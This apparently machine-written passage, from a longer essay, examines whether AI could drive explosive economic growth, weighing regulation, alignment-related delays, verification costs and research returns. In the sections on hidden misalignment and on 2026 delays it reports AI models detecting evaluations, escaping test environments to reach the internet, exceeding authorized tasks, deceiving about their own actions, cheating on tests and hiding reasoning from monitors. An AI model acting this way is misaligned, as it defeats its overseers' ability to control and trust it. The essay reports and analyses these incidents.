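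The other federal proposals are narrower or further from passage. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but only for systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, which is not yet a bill, would go much further. It would require every AI company to hold a public charter, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems to get federal approval before release (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)).

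The EU's AI Act is already law, and since February 2025 it has banned a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. An amendment delayed its main duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and education, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The official reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only buy time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

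The high-risk rules allow these uses if companies meet the requirements, so they are more likely to raise costs and delay products than to reserve whole occupations for humans. The EU also produces only about a sixth of gross world product. If its growth stayed at 3%, the rest of the world would have to grow by about 35% a year for world growth to reach the 30% threshold.

An agreement between the United States and China could restrict much more. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's government said the two countries should keep AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A binding limit on training would need inspections that both countries trust, and neither has announced any.

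American voters have become an important source of resistance. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56% of respondents rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure doesn't show what voters want, but a poll by the news site Transformer found that they want the next president to support an AI slowdown. Many people who want a slowdown may be concerned about safety, electricity bills or their own jobs, and each of these concerns leads to different laws.

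Voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centers. These can push construction to other counties, states or countries, and they make it harder to find enough electricity. To slow AI worldwide, similar measures would have to pass in most places with spare power and land. But on November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would ease federal permitting, one of the obstacles Dourado describes, and protect households from the cost of supplying data centers with power.

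## Delays from unsolved alignment

A company with every permit it needs may still hold back an AI system because it doesn't trust the system to follow instructions. This alignment problem is unsolved, and Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways it could slow growth without any new law.

A hospital might refuse to use an AI agent in its pharmacy, since a wrong drug order could kill a patient. It might let the agent write orders but have a pharmacist check every one. Or it might let the agent handle routine orders and leave important decisions, such as which drugs to stock, to its managers. If people fear AI agents that act too independently, developers may build this last restriction into their products by making agents that decide less on their own. The pace of human decisions then limits everything else.

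### How much distrust it would take

In the growth formulas, all three responses raise f. Erdil and Besiroglu test the objection with f at 25% and σ at one third. With these values, output rises eightfold if displaced workers move and twofold if they don't. Growth reaches 30% a year only if the eightfold rise happens within about eight years, or the twofold rise within about two and a half.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that alignment problems this severe could plausibly block explosive growth, but they consider both numbers pessimistic and judge the objection unlikely to succeed. They seem to underestimate how hard the deadline would be to meet. Firms have adopted earlier technologies slowly, and eight years is very little time to automate three quarters of the world economy's work. If people still did a quarter of all tasks because they distrusted AI, growth would probably stay below the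 threshold even with workers free to move.

But unsolved alignment would block explosive growth only until researchers solved it, because f, the share of tasks held back from machines, could then fall from 25% to zero. Suppose machines are 100 times as productive as people at the tasks they take over. With a quarter of tasks held back, output levels off at about 6.6 times its starting value. If researchers then solve alignment and machines take over the rest, output rises another fifteenfold, or 31% a year if the rise takes ten years. Developers could have built much of the technology during the delay, so the second rise might be faster than the first.

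### Visible errors and hidden misalignment

AI is untrustworthy today in large part because it makes ordinary mistakes. A language model asked for references may list correctly formatted papers that don't exist. Such mistakes matter more in long tasks. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and never corrects itself will finish only 37% of 100-step tasks without an error, compared with 90% for an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right.

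Users notice these failures and suffer much of the harm, so they limit what they let AI do and pay more for systems that make fewer mistakes. This gives developers a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. Such unreliability can delay adoption considerably, but the delay should shrink as the systems improve.

Hidden misalignment does not slow deployment until the harm comes to light. An agent might write excellent code while also weakening the software that monitors it, or behave well only when it detects a test. Its owner would see good results and give it more work. If the harm is a catastrophe, the catastrophe itself, rather than caution, may end growth.

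Tests may not reveal misalignment before a model is released. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and found that the model often recognized when it was being evaluated. Transformer reports that Apollo concluded the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

A developer also has less reason to hold back a dangerous model than society does. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $50 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so releasing the model does the world more harm than good on average. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it still profits on average.

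Competition further weakens the incentive to wait. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after a dispute over safety limits, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He added that the field has no reliable way to align its systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

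### When human checking becomes the limit

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around the need to check AI's work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) In their model, the cost of having AI do a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result falls much more slowly, because people have limited time and some results take years to judge. The set of tasks AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the set people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the real value of AI's output cannot exceed what society can verify.

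This fits the history of AI products. Chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge within seconds, spread first. A ten-year investment plan is much harder to check, even if an AI system can write one just as easily.

Catalini and colleagues also expect good checkers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing it in junior jobs, which AI is taking over. Senior experts have reason to sell their knowledge as training data for the systems that will replace them. In this model, alignment also decays as AI takes on more work, unless people put more effort into oversight.

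The growth formulas can show how tight a limit checking would be. Let v be the time it takes to check a piece of work, as a fraction of the time a person would need to do it. If people keep a share f of tasks and also check everything else, and AI's own labor is free, output can rise by a factor of at most

[f + (1−f)·v^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

The results in the table are for σ = 1/3, with workers able to move. Each cell gives final output as a multiple of initial output, followed by the longest period over which that rise would average at least 30% a year.

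| Checking time (v) | People keep a quarter of tasks and check the rest | AI does every task and people only check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (8 years) | No limit |
| 1% | 6.6 (7 years) | 100 (18 years) |
| 5% | 4.8 (6 years) | 20 (11 years) |
| 10% | 3.8 (5 years) | 10 (9 years) |
| 20% | 2.8 (4 years) | 5 (6 years) |

If checking takes a tenth as long as the work itself, it cuts the eightfold gain by more than half. If AI does everything except the checking, the same amount of checking still allows a tenfold rise. Firms can also reduce v by checking only a sample. A bank that fully reviews one loan decision in twenty uses about 5% of the original effort for checking. Sampling works well for frequent, small errors, but it could easily miss a rare error that bankrupts the bank.

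One weakness of the theory as an objection to explosive growth is that Catalini and colleagues themselves expect firms to skip verification. Each firm keeps the profit from unverified work, while much of the risk falls on others. They fear a "Hollow Economy," in which measured output soars while its real usefulness declines. GWP counts whatever buyers pay for, so it could grow explosively in that economy, at least until buyers discovered the defects. Verification limits measured growth only where customers, insurers or courts insist on it.

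### Can AI do the checking?

AI can do some of the checking too, but systems trained on similar data may share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of its tasks and a second AI system catches nine out of ten of those mistakes. The error rate falls to 0.2%, and a third system that is equally accurate would reduce it to 0.02% if its failures were independent of the second's. But if every checker misses the same half of the original mistakes, the error rate can't fall below 1%, however many checkers a firm adds. Catalini and colleagues make this criticism and warn that AI verification can create false confidence.

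The problem is more serious for work that is hard to check. A program can mechanically check each step of a formal mathematical proof, so it will catch errors missed by the AI that wrote the proof. Software tests and measurements of physical products offer similar but weaker protection. No such procedure exists for hiring decisions or legal strategies.

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its isolated research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Outside review was also useful. Two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

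AI might also do the research that would make checking less necessary. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development that AI systems did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). That figure covers AI research in general, not just alignment. If agents can do as large a share of alignment research, developers could put far more effort into it than the few human specialists can provide, and the delay might be short.

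Automated researchers should find it easiest to fix failures that a test can score, such as invented references, because they can try many remedies and keep whatever raises the score. Hidden misalignment has no agreed score, so it may be the kind of problem on which they need the most human help.

### Delays and releases in 2026

Until 2026, the idea that developers would hold back their own models for safety reasons was mostly theoretical. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that some of their models had left their test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies had paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased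 AI Models*, Anthropic reported on October 9 that its model Claude had exceeded its authorized tasks during testing, and later ended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

In August, OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said that month that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out. Astra came out on September 3, a few weeks after news of the delay. OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach its "critical" threshold, so the public version refuses advanced offensive tasks, and business customers cannot use it until an administrator switches it on (The Next Web, 2026). The refused tasks are a small part of what the model can do.

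Later in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed after 11 days, with internet access blocked. The company also canceled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more deceptive about its own actions, according to PYMNTS.

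Jain described a tradeoff behind this failure. Users want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but a more persistent agent is also more likely to exceed what they authorized. If that tradeoff is hard to avoid, fixing ordinary unreliability could make misalignment worse.

The cancellation did not delay OpenAI for long. It released the next version seven weeks later, on November 17 (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). According to OpenAI, the new version scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

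A single seven-week delay would have almost no effect on growth over a decade, but a seven-week delay to every new model would slow it noticeably. Suppose AI is on course to raise output tenfold in eight years, or 33% a year, with a new generation of models every six months. If each generation takes seven weeks longer and pushes back all later ones, the tenfold rise takes a little over ten years and growth falls to 25% a year. This probably overstates the effect, because a developer can keep learning from a model before selling it.

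Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described an unreleased system, "Model 2," that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company said it routinely trains models it has no plans to release, so withholding this one was not a safety decision. But the example shows that a model can speed up AI research without reaching customers. Withholding models slows the rest of the economy more than it slows AI labs, which makes a later surge in growth more likely.

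The strongest evidence for longer delays came on November 24. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside the two companies and reported that many employees doubt their employers can safely release the most advanced internal models. Some want to stop training new ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes two of their worries. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat on the tests and get around safeguards. The other is that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

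Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it may hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases and that models must now pass an alignment evaluation before even its own staff can use them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. One option under discussion is to offer the strongest models only through narrower products for business, science and mathematics. That could still bring large gains in research, but much smaller ones in the many ordinary jobs that explosive growth would have to include.

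These concerns deserve weight because the employees have seen the models and raised them even though they have a financial interest in selling the models. But they are anonymous opinions about what should happen, and the companies have strong reasons to do otherwise. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, and its spending commitments run to almost $901 billion by 2045. The share of US businesses using AI also kept rising during the months when the incidents became public. So far, safety problems have delayed models by weeks and restricted some of their uses, which is far too little to keep growth below 30%. That would take delays of years or a lasting decision to keep the best models internal, and neither company has announced either.

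### How long would it be worth waiting?

Even if developers are impatient, a society might decide to wait. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. Society in the model can stop at any time and keep its gains.

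The best time to stop using AI depends on the value of a year of life, which for an average American is about $250,000, or six times annual consumption. It comes when that multiple reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which here is 10. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How fast it rises depends on a parameter, γ. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

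In Jones's model, if γ, which measures risk aversion, is 1, society should run AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, below the threshold of 6, and society should not start. Jones says he made up these risk levels to illustrate the tradeoff.

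In the same model, with explosive growth of 30% a year, an annual risk of 1% and γ = 2, society should use AI for about five years, by which time consumption has roughly quadrupled. It should refuse from the start only if the annual risk is above about 5%. A fairly cautious society might therefore choose a short period of explosive growth and then stop. Poorer countries should accept more risk, and might go ahead while rich ones wait, because at half the average American's consumption, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times annual consumption when γ is 2.

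In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, but AI can also save lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
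| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies taking only a small risk, because the benefit of consumption has an upper limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones leaves out the option of reducing the risk first, but notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower it.

His numbers imply that, at γ = 2 and 10% growth, postponing AI by a year sacrifices so little welfare that it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.6 points, because people die while they wait. A society that believed its alignment researchers were making steady progress would have good reason to give them several more years, which would postpone explosive growth but not slow it once it began.

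Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for gradual adoption using a model economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. In their numerical example, people initially see a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the danger takes 20 years on average to become apparent. After 20 years with no sign of danger, their estimate falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

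The best policy is to start with the least harmful sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster does annual damage of one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because it would also do more damage, and because a few years' delay matters less when the eventual gains are larger.

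Even a hundredfold gain, spread over 40 to 60 years, would bring growth of only 8% to 12% a year. But Acemoglu and Lensman's schedule is what a wise planner would choose. They expect private firms to adopt the technology much faster, because firms ignore part of the harm to others. Keeping firms to the planner's schedule would require taxes or temporary bans in the riskiest sectors. The schedule also assumes, for simplicity, that society learns just as much about the danger however little it uses the technology. If people discover problems mainly through use, they would learn less from a very slow start, and the case for waiting would be weaker.

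The model also requires the new technology's growth rate to stay below the 4% annual rate at which people discount the future, because otherwise future output would have infinite value. As growth approaches that limit, the best level of adoption falls to zero. Growth of 30% a year is far above it, so the 40- and 60-year schedules are not estimates of how long a society should take to adopt AI that could cause explosive growth.

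## Diminishing returns in research

Even if a society set millions of AI systems to work on science and engineering, growth could disappoint, because discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. The case for explosive growth already accounts for this through the returns to research, r, which Erdil and Besiroglu set at 0.32. Critics can reply that r will fall below that, or that a single number doesn't capture the steps in research that no amount of intelligence can speed up.

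### Where the figure of 0.32 comes from

An idea production function is an equation that links research effort to the growth of technology. In the version used so far, φ measures how much harder research gets as technology advances, and λ measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress. If φ were zero, a fixed number of researchers could raise technology by the same percentage every year forever. Most growth models published in the decade before 2017 assumed this. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) checked the assumption against data on industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while output per researcher fell sharply.

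The 2017 working paper's best example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. For the US economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Total factor productivity growth slowed somewhat meanwhile, so growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

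These trends are enough to calculate r. When technology grows steadily, the extra research effort must offset the extra difficulty, so φ times the growth of technology equals λ times the growth of research. That makes r, which is λ/φ, the growth of technology divided by the growth of research. US TFP has grown by about 1.5% a year and research effort by 4.3%, so r is about 0.35. Because TFP growth also slowed, Bloom and colleagues replace the 4.3% with the fall in research productivity, a little over 5% a year. With λ set at 1, their φ is 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published article, so r is 0.29 or 0.32. Lowering λ to 0.75 also reduces φ by about a quarter, which leaves r almost unchanged.

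Symbols vary between papers. Bloom and colleagues call this exponent β, a symbol used here for the returns to capital. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes his equation for the yearly gain in technology instead of its growth rate, so his φ equals 1 minus the φ used here. A value of 3.1 here is −2.1 in his notation, and his φ of 0.9 would mean very mild diminishing returns.

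The working paper also estimates φ field by field, and the resulting values of r differ enormously.

| Field | φ | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed US firms, by several measures of growth | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

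Chips have the highest returns to research, even though the field needed 18 times as many researchers, because chips improved so much. Demand for computing made it worthwhile to keep adding researchers, and each doubling of research effort eventually produced a 32-fold improvement, compared with about 10 to 17% in corn.

For the economy as a whole, the boost to growth from even a large increase in research effort fades quickly. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten overnight and effort then stays at that level. With r at 0.32 and λ at 1, the growth of technology jumps from 1.5% to 15% a year, then falls to 4.5% after five years and below 3% after ten. By then technology is about 75% better than at the start. Research effort has to keep rising to sustain faster growth, so explosive growth depends heavily on whether output feeds back into research.

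### How low r would have to be

Growth accelerates when r + β is above 1. If r fell from 0.32 to 0.1, β would have to be above 0.9 instead of 0.68. That threshold is still below 1, the value of β suggested by copying factories, so the objection looks weak on this test.

It looks stronger once speed comes into it. If λ is 1, and capital and technology grow in balance, the growth rate rises in proportion to

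Y^((r+β−1)/(r+β))

With r at 0.32 and β at 1, the exponent is 0.24, so output has to rise more than 13,000-fold before the growth rate rises tenfold. An economy that started at 3% a year would take about 124 years to reach 30% this way. The next table shows how long it would take from higher starting rates, where the starting rate is the growth rate soon after machines become able to do all work.

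| Growth at the start | r = 0.32, β = 1 | r = 0.32, β = 0.9 | r = 0.1, β = 1 | r = 0.1, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69 years | 93 years | 184 years | Never |
| 10% | 28 years | 37 years | 73 years | Never |
| 20% | 7 years | 9 years | 18 years | Never |

A fall in r from 0.32 to 0.1 therefore more than doubles the wait, even where it doesn't stop the acceleration. But the wait varies as much across the rows as across the columns. The economy's growth rate when machines first take over matters most, and it depends on how quickly investment can add machine workers. A forecast of explosive growth within a decade or two requires either a high starting rate or returns to research well above 0.32 in the fields AI works on.

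### When the easy discoveries run out

There are good reasons to expect r to fall eventually. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) that acceleration in any field is only the early part of an S-shaped curve, because the field eventually reaches a physical limit. Mathematics sets limits too. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Decades of research had brought the exponent down from 3, but no further research will lower it below 2.25.

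The historical r also comes from nearly a century in which new fields kept opening as old ones matured. Bloom and colleagues describe the sequence of steam, electricity, the combustion engine, semiconductors and gene editing. If AI puts a century's worth of research effort into today's fields in five years, it might exhaust them before anyone has found the next ones, or it might find the next ones sooner too. We have no data on research at that speed, and the case for a lower r rests mostly on this kind of reasoning.

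AI could also change which ideas researchers pursue. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining similar ideas, which is easy but brings small gains, and combining distant ones, which is risky but can bring large gains. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps every competitor, so a successful inventor has a shorter monopoly before someone else's product replaces it. Beyond a certain level of automation, the effect of shorter monopolies can dominate, and firms switch to safer, smaller projects. Knowledge may still grow faster for a while because the small advances come so often, but in some of the simulations growth peaks and then declines.

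Evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows the range of topics scientists study. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. They also cite work finding that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led biologists to study proteins they had neglected. A 4.6% narrowing is small next to a threefold increase in papers, although scientists who already published more may have been more likely to adopt AI.

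However, part of the historical decline may have causes other than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues suggest that established firms may have shifted toward research that protects their market position, or that cuts in basic research have left later researchers with less to build on. If so, AI research aimed at real improvements could have a higher r than the past century suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu think it "very unlikely" that harder research will block explosive growth, though they acknowledge having little evidence on how r will change.

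### Steps that more intelligence cannot hurry

Benjamin Jones, the Northwestern economist who found 30% growth implausible, studies bottlenecks inside research itself. His model divides a research project into tasks, some done by people and some by machines, with σ set at 0.5. In the model, a laboratory spends a fixed budget wherever it helps most. In the United States, people account for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials for the rest. The table shows how much research would initially speed up if AI were infinitely productive at the tasks it does.

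| What AI does with infinite productivity | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines and materials now do | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines and materials now do | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of human research tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus 50% of human research tasks | 9 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human research tasks | 225 times |

These results follow the earlier formula for output when workers can move, with f as the share of research spending that AI does not affect. For a tenfold acceleration, AI has to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do, however good it is at the tasks it does. Jones also considers machines that take over every research task but are no better, relative to their cost, than the ones laboratories use now. If machines start with half the tasks and a third of the spending, this speeds up progress only 2.25-fold.

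The value of σ has better support here than in most of the growth literature. Jones and a co-author estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, from how the output of research teams varied with the people in them, and the median was about 0.5. However, that measures how well one person can substitute for another, and machines may be different. As further evidence, Jones notes that telescopes and microscopes improve on human eyesight almost without limit, and that AlphaFold transformed one step of drug design, but progress in the wider fields did not explode.

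He expects large gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. Weak links across the economy then further limit how much these gains raise overall growth. He calls these two limits the double bottleneck.

The model understates the problem in one respect, because it measures the cost of research in money. A laboratory in the model can move its budget to the steps that AI can't do. But a clinical trial also takes time, which more money can only partly reduce. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Doctors have to watch how patients' lungs change over many months, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well (*Insilico Medicine Doses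 First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026).

However, a long wait does not by itself mean slow growth. Suppose a drug takes six years to discover and six more to test, and AI makes the discovery instant. Each drug then arrives after six years instead of twelve. If AI also supplies ten times as many good candidates, and companies test them all at once, ten times as many drugs will reach patients each year after the first six years. A shortage of patients, doctors and hospital beds for the trials would reduce that number.

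Waiting lowers the growth rate itself when each round of research depends on the results of the last. If every round takes four years, technology has to become almost three times as good in each round to sustain growth of 30% a year. Medicine probably works this way to some extent, since researchers learn from failed trials what to try next. Clinical trials are close to the worst case, because research rounds are shorter in most of the economy. Engineers can test a new battery, robot hand or chip design in weeks or months.

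### Feedback between fields

Both versions of the objection are easiest to state when research is treated as a single activity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough reply, treats it as a network of fields. Better software speeds up research on chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

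The four economists state the condition exactly using a table of all the inputs that can accumulate, such as software, chips and data. Each entry is the percentage by which 1% more of one input speeds up additions to another. Growth is explosive when the largest eigenvalue of this table is above 1. Roughly speaking, this means that if all the inputs grow by 1% in the right proportions, the additions to each grow by more than 1%.

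A simplified case with two fields shows why this changes the conclusion. Let the effective number of AI researchers depend on the quality of software multiplied by the performance of chips. Suppose AI does a share a of software research and a share b of chip research, and people do the rest in constant numbers. If σ is 1, so that there are no weak links, progress accelerates when

a·r(software) + b·r(chips) > 1

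Suppose that software has an r of 0.8. Automating all of software research then gives 0.8, which is below 1, so progress fades. But chips have an r of about 5. If AI also does 5% of chip research, that adds 0.25, which raises the sum to 1.05, and progress accelerates. A little automation in a field with high returns can therefore make up for low returns in another.

Davidson and colleagues find something similar in a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. When software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. Weak links do not prevent this as long as AI automates further tasks fast enough.

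This is a good answer to the claim that an r of 0.32 rules out explosive growth, since that figure is an average and AI need not spread its effort evenly across fields. The argument also works if humans still do 95% of research outside software. But it depends on AI doing all software research, including any part that needs judgment about what is worth trying. Software is also one of the fields where r is most uncertain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think r for software is around 1, possibly slightly higher, and give the software loop about an even chance of accelerating by itself. They cite an estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

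### Has AI progress become self-sustaining?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback from AI to AI research is already strong enough to sustain accelerating progress. "Recursive self-improvement" is a loose term for AI that speeds up AI research, so they define a stricter one, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities would keep improving at a rising rate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

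The calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is r for AI software. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year while research inputs have roughly tripled, which gives an r of 1. The second is how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and the third is how much better software adds to capability. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The third number is estimated at 6.5 points for each unit of the natural log of efficiency, or about 4.5 points when efficiency doubles. The product exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

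Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies found no clear benefit from AI for engineers, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. They think even fourfold is probably an overestimate, but they think the effect of each point has been growing, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

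The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. Other estimates they list put the improvement in AI software at tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to around 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4% a point and the loop is far from self-sustaining.

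The two papers share an author, Basil Halperin, and mostly address different questions, although they sound opposed. Davidson and colleagues work out what follows once AI does all software research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI helps now, when it does only part of that research.

Davidson and colleagues also count the loop in which output pays for more research, while Cunningham and colleagues describe it but leave it out of their calibration. Including it could change the answer. By their formula, a loop at 9% a point has a strength of about 0.6. Spending on training compute would supply the missing 0.4 if each point on the index raised the available funds by a little over 6%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, or around 10% a point, so the condition may already hold for a single company, although some of that growth would have come without better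 models. It doesn't hold for the world economy, where AI's effect on GDP is still far below 6% a point. If the whole industry bought more chips, it would also raise their price considerably, whereas a single company's purchases would have little effect.

A third difference is what counts as capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad ability to do economically valuable work. The loop requires only the narrow ability. A singularity in software could therefore have little effect on GWP, because AI could improve faster and faster at coding and optimization while a lack of data slowed its progress at tasks such as running a warehouse or treating a patient.

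They also expect growth to come in spurts. If training a model requires two processes and AI speeds up only one of them, the other soon takes up nearly all the time and progress slows again. Some gains also have low limits. For example, a program that uses a chip at half its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

### What AI research achieved in 2026

The independent evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

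This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up research with an experimental side. AI research also involves many experiments, though they run on computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10% to the final training of products. But a doubled rate of progress doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's computing power was also growing. It also doesn't show much about tasks that are hard to specify.

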